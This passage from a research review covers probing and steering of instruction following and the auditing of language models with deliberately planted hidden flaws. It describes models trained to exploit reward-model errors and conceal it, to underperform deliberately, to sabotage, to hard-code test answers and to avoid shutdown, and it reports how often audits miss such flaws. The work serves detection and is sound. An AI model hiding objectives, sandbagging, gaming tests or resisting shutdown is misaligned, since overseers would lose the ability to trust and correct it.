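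In Llama, the signal was close to zero for open-ended text on every task except topic and toxicity. However, this text also lacked the chat formatting the other prompts had, which may explain part of the difference. Requests in the chat format but without the constraint would be a better comparison.

### Can success be predicted before the response begins?

The two studies appear to disagree about when the signal arises. Heo and colleagues predicted success from activations recorded before the first word of the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that prediction accuracy stayed near 50% until the response began and then rose to between 85% and 95%. They conclude that models monitor their responses as they write and do little planning in advance.

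Rocchetti and Ferrara's design could not have detected planning. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations before the response depend only on the prompt. The study paired each prompt with both right and wrong responses, most of which the model had not written, so these activations were identical for the two labels and no probe could have done better than guessing. Heo and colleagues labelled each prompt by the model's own response, so a probe could have predicted the label, although the instruction type may account for their result.

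Other studies that use a model's own responses suggest that its success can be predicted before it answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict success on maths and programming problems, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.91. A classifier given only the words of the problem usually did worse, but for one model it did slightly better on programming (0.83 compared with 0.81). For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probe's AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the model reasoned for longer, while the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. This may be because a model's activations at the start determine less of the outcome when it reasons at length.

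Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested instructions directly and on larger models. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, wording and style. One instruction went in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the other in the user's message. All eight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When given both, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases. Since they could follow each instruction alone, these differences were not due to a lack of skill.

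In Rocchetti and Ferrara's experiments, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which side would win before the model started its response. Its balanced accuracy was 97% (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes). The best probes scored 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, at positions close to the start or end of the response.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues anticipated that the probes might only be recognising the instruction type, so they trained a second classifier using only the instruction pair, the style of the two prompts and which instruction was in the system prompt. It scored 80%, 75% and 77% on the three models, so the probes seem to have found something beyond these features.

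But this comparison favors the probes. Suppose a model always answers in English. It follows the system prompt when the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for Spanish, and it follows the user when the requests are swapped. The outcome depends on the combination of pair and order, which the second classifier can't represent because it has only one weight for each pair and one for the order. Part of the probes' advantage may come from preferences like this.

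Probes again transferred poorly between categories of instruction, averaging 50% accuracy on Qwen and 56% on gpt-oss-20b when trained on one category and tested on another. Probes trained and tested on the same category reached only 68% and 65%, far below the accuracy of probes trained on all categories. Smaller training sets might explain some of this gap, but the probes trained on all categories might also have used differences between categories to predict which side usually wins. These results extend the earlier finding to a 20-billion-parameter model, the largest whose activations any of these studies examined.

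### Steering towards one behaviour

Researchers have also steered models by adding directions to their activations as they write. A direction that represented instruction following in general should help the model follow any instruction in the prompt. When Heo and colleagues steered with the direction from their probes, success rates rose by two to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% for Mistral. Random directions lowered success rates slightly.

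The reverse test was less convincing. Steering Mistral away from success lowered its success rate to 54%, compared with 56% for a random direction, although the researchers had kept the steering weak to protect response quality. They had also trained the direction on the same prompts they used for steering. When they used separate prompts, the results were similar but slightly worse.

Larger effects come from vectors built for one instruction at a time. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) added an instruction, such as a request for JSON, to many prompts and averaged the resulting changes in activations to get a vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered prompts without the instruction. The models met the format requirement about 30% of the time, up from about 10%.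 When the prompt contained the instruction, steering clearly helped two of the four models.

A vector that makes a model write JSON when nobody has asked for it represents JSON output, not instruction following. Similarly, when Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions to avoid a word, adding them made the word more likely, because the vectors had captured the word but not the instruction to avoid it. Subtracting a vector for including the word did make the model avoid it.

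Results from sparse autoencoders are similar. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that became active when a prompt contained an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French." Many of these features responded to words such as "French" and "translate". Steering with a single feature never produced a correct translation. Steering with about 15 features worked best, with a strict success rate of around 25% in that test, and adding more made the results worse.

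Vectors built from a single wording hardly worked for a rephrased instruction, so He and colleagues used six wordings in several languages. Their looser measure, which reached about 70%, also counted responses that showed some sign of the instruction without carrying it out. In one such response, the model inserted the phrase "French translation" into a garbled English sentence, as one might expect from features that promote words about French.

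An experimenter can separate obedience from a preferred format by steering with the same vector while swapping the instructions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B with four of their pairs. They steered with the average direction of four probes, one for each pair. The share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

Between JSON and plain English, the vector produced plain English 85% of the time when the system prompt asked for it, but had almost no effect when the system prompt asked for JSON. Tense was similarly one-sided, though the checking program also counted some future-tense responses as present. In these two pairs, the vector seems to have favoured one kind of output. For bulleted or numbered lists, and for opening with "Hello" or "Greetings", it worked whichever instruction was in the system prompt. A preference for one format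 can't explain that, so the vector may contain a signal, shared by these two pairs, for favouring the system prompt's instruction. But the researchers built the vector from the same four pairs and have not tested it on the other 37.

High probe accuracy was a poor guide to which direction would work. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share only to 15.6%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) also warns that steering too strongly can degrade the text. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried one of the other directions, the checking program counted 27.6% of responses as following the system prompt, but 98.3% of all responses were repetitive loops.

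## How the checks perform on language models with known hidden flaws

A developer who checks a language model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the check missed something. To measure how often a check misses flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, so they train a flaw into a model and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it. Adebayo and colleagues graded heatmaps this way, using hospital tags. Flaws are harder to find in a language model than in an image classifier because they may appear in only a few of the many conversations the model could have.

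Researchers call such models "model organisms" and usually make one by fine-tuning an existing language model on text that demonstrates or describes the flaw. They often train the model further to deny having the flaw. The investigators are people or another language model working as an agent. With "black-box" access, they can only send text to the model and read its replies, while "white-box" access also lets them read or change its activations. Some tools also need the model as it was before the fine-tuning.

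Success can mean naming the flaw, picking out the altered models from a group, or predicting a model's answers to new questions. These tasks differ in difficulty, so we can't tell which check is better by comparing success rates from different experiments.

### A model that exploits reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this type in 2025. They taught a model that reward models make 52 particular errors, which were made up. They then trained it to exploit such errors, and after that to hide that it was doing so. One example, given in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), is that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Here the intended concept is a helpful response, and the proxy is whatever the model has learned that reward models prefer.

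*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the experiment, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. The experiment also introduced a black-box technique in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to hide its objective when replying as the assistant, but the messages it wrote as the user could still reveal it. Some of the search still took tens of researcher-hours without success.

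All the teams examined the same model, so their results show that people could find this flaw but not how often they would find others. The experiment also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because measuring one requires models without a planted flaw.

Kocher and colleagues describe another experiment with five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks and three of which were benign. The auditing team had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tests, and it classified only one of the five correctly.

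Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

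### Success rates over many models

AuditBench repeats the search on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or a secret preference for Russia's interests. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on chats that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, SFT and KTO.

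The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small language model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each target and tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
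|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent begins, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

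The three best tools are all black-box. "Automated prompts" means that a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. Without these prompts, the agent did not use text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. When the researchers planted the behaviour with documents and used SFT to prevent confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost four points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder.

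A tool can also produce a useful clue that the agent fails to use. One model wrote code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, so these figures measure the tool and the agent together.

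The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained with SFT not to confess it. On models that had learned it from chats and been trained with KTO, the agent succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. Text continuation reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because those models had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour, which would not exist for a flaw that arose in ordinary training.

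Allowing ten guesses also makes the test lenient, because a developer with ten suspicions would still have to find out which, if any, was right. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would make a convincing case against a sound model.

#### Comparing a flawed model with a control

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five flawed models with a control. The flawed models show behaviours such as sycophancy or avoiding shutdown, but only in narrow situations. The method trains both models in each pair further while changing only a small share of their parameters, and measures how quickly the behaviour spreads to other situations.

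With 5% of the parameters, the flawed model showed the behaviour more than its control did in all five pairs, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The best share of parameters was usually 3% to 10%, but for laziness it was 10% to 50%. A developer examining an unfamiliar model would have to know which behaviour to score and would usually have no matched control. The same difficulty limits comparisons between heatmaps.

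#### Predicting a model's decisions

Someone who can name a flaw may still not be able to predict when it will affect an answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) test prediction directly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation that cited other information, and the rest learned no explanation.

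An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the logit lens, which uses the model's final layer to turn activations from earlier layers into words.

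Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. The gradient-based scores reflected which information changed the decision, while the other tools mainly reflected what the prompt contained. Here the researchers knew each rule, so they could verify this distinction between using a concept and encoding it.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

These experiments are informative about real models only if planted flaws resemble those that develop in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason to doubt this. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five positions:

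$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\Big).$$

The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the passages were unrelated to it. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". Adding the differences to the model's activations made it write text similar to its training data.

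The researchers gave these results to an agent and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Identifying the details was much harder, and the first agent scored at least four out of five on only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always making cakes more likely. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the difference with its value from the original model. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

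Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. Even one ordinary passage for every ten training documents made a large difference, and when there were equal amounts of each, no agent's average score exceeded two out of five. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. If natural flaws come from such training, tools that succeed on narrowly trained models may be detecting the narrow training rather than the flaw.

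#### Replies to the objection

Mixing in other text may weaken the flaw as well as the traces. In one case, a Llama model lost its traces but also adopted the false facts less fully. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They built 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, using seven training methods.

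One of the tools tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Mixing in unrelated data is therefore not a dependable way to make planted flaws realistic.

Other results from the same experiment support the objection. Szablewski and colleagues planted some behaviours by altering part of the data in a model's normal DPO training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They also trained clean models to imitate flawed ones. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% in the models with altered DPO data and 16.3% in the imitators. The imitators displayed the behaviours about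 as often as the models they imitated, so their lower detection rate came mainly from how they had acquired the behaviours.

Kocher and colleagues reply with a better tool. Their method, Diff Mining, compares the scores that two models give each possible next word *v* after the same text *x*:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{original}}(x).$$

It then identifies the words that most often have the largest increases across many ordinary texts. This worked better than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training data. On an open copy of the Anthropic model, it found words, including "chocolate", that were related to at least a third of the 52 invented errors.

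An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out what the model does with chocolate. Kocher and colleagues already had a list of errors to match the words against, which is easier than inferring the errors from the words. Diff Mining also needs the original model. For a flaw from early training, there may be no earlier version that lacks the flaw but is otherwise similar.

Training a flaw into a model can also make the flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that training had damaged the ability of models from *Pando* to hold a conversation. When asked, one released model gave reasons for its decisions only after it was retrained with DPO. Across 80 retrained models, the logit lens improved most on those that had recovered the most general ability. Some failures of white-box tools may therefore come from damage to the models, although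 this evidence is only a correlation.

Wang and colleagues also planted proxies that a medical model might acquire, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They verified each with a conflict test on pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, age or race. In these models too, damage from the training affected how well the tools recovered the bias.

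#### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched replies to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, rather than planting flaws, and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The names suggested that the function returned numbers between the two inputs, but its arithmetic gave a different range. The model used the names as a proxy for what the code computes. It described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

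The researchers then tested whether white-box tools helped an agent predict which edits would change a behaviour. They tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a model that describes activations in words. The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from reading the conversation alone, although in earlier work all three had helped to find planted flaws. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

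This is the most direct evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. However, predicting the effect of a proposed edit is a different task from discovering a hidden flaw, so the results are not directly comparable. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, since using these could come close to running the experiment itself. The edits did find causes, for about one or two dollars per investigation.

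### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a proxy. The check detects 60% of such proxies and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Among 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have a proxy, and the check would miss 120 of them. It would also clear 665 of the 700 sound models. A clean result therefore leaves a probability of

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.12}{0.785} \approx 15\%.$$

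The clean result has halved the risk. An alarm would have raised it to 84%.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the detection rates for natural flaws. Behavioural checks also rely on the model acting in tests as it does in use. The next table shows the effect of changing the detection rate while keeping the other two figures the same. Three of the rates come from AuditBench, where success meant that one of ten guesses was right, so they only roughly approximate the rate at which a check would detect a proxy.

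| Detection rate | Chance of a proxy after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 86.6% (text continuation, easiest models) | 6% |
| 60% (the example above) | 15% |
| 35.5% (chat only, all models) | 23% |
| 22.2% (average over tools, hardest models) | 26% |

With the lowest detection rate, a clean result hardly changes the developer's estimate. The false-alarm rate has much less effect on the estimate after a clean result. Raising it from 5% to 20% would increase the probability of a proxy after a clean result only from 15% to 18%, but would reduce the probability after an alarm from 84% to 56%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a tester would need to check about 59 sound models with no false alarms.

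A second clean result from a check with the same error rates would lower the 15% to 7% if the two checks erred independently. If the second check missed the same proxies and raised the same false alarms, the chance would stay at 15%. On the hardest AuditBench models, nearly every tool did about as badly as plain chatting or worse, so a developer can't assume that several checks err independently.
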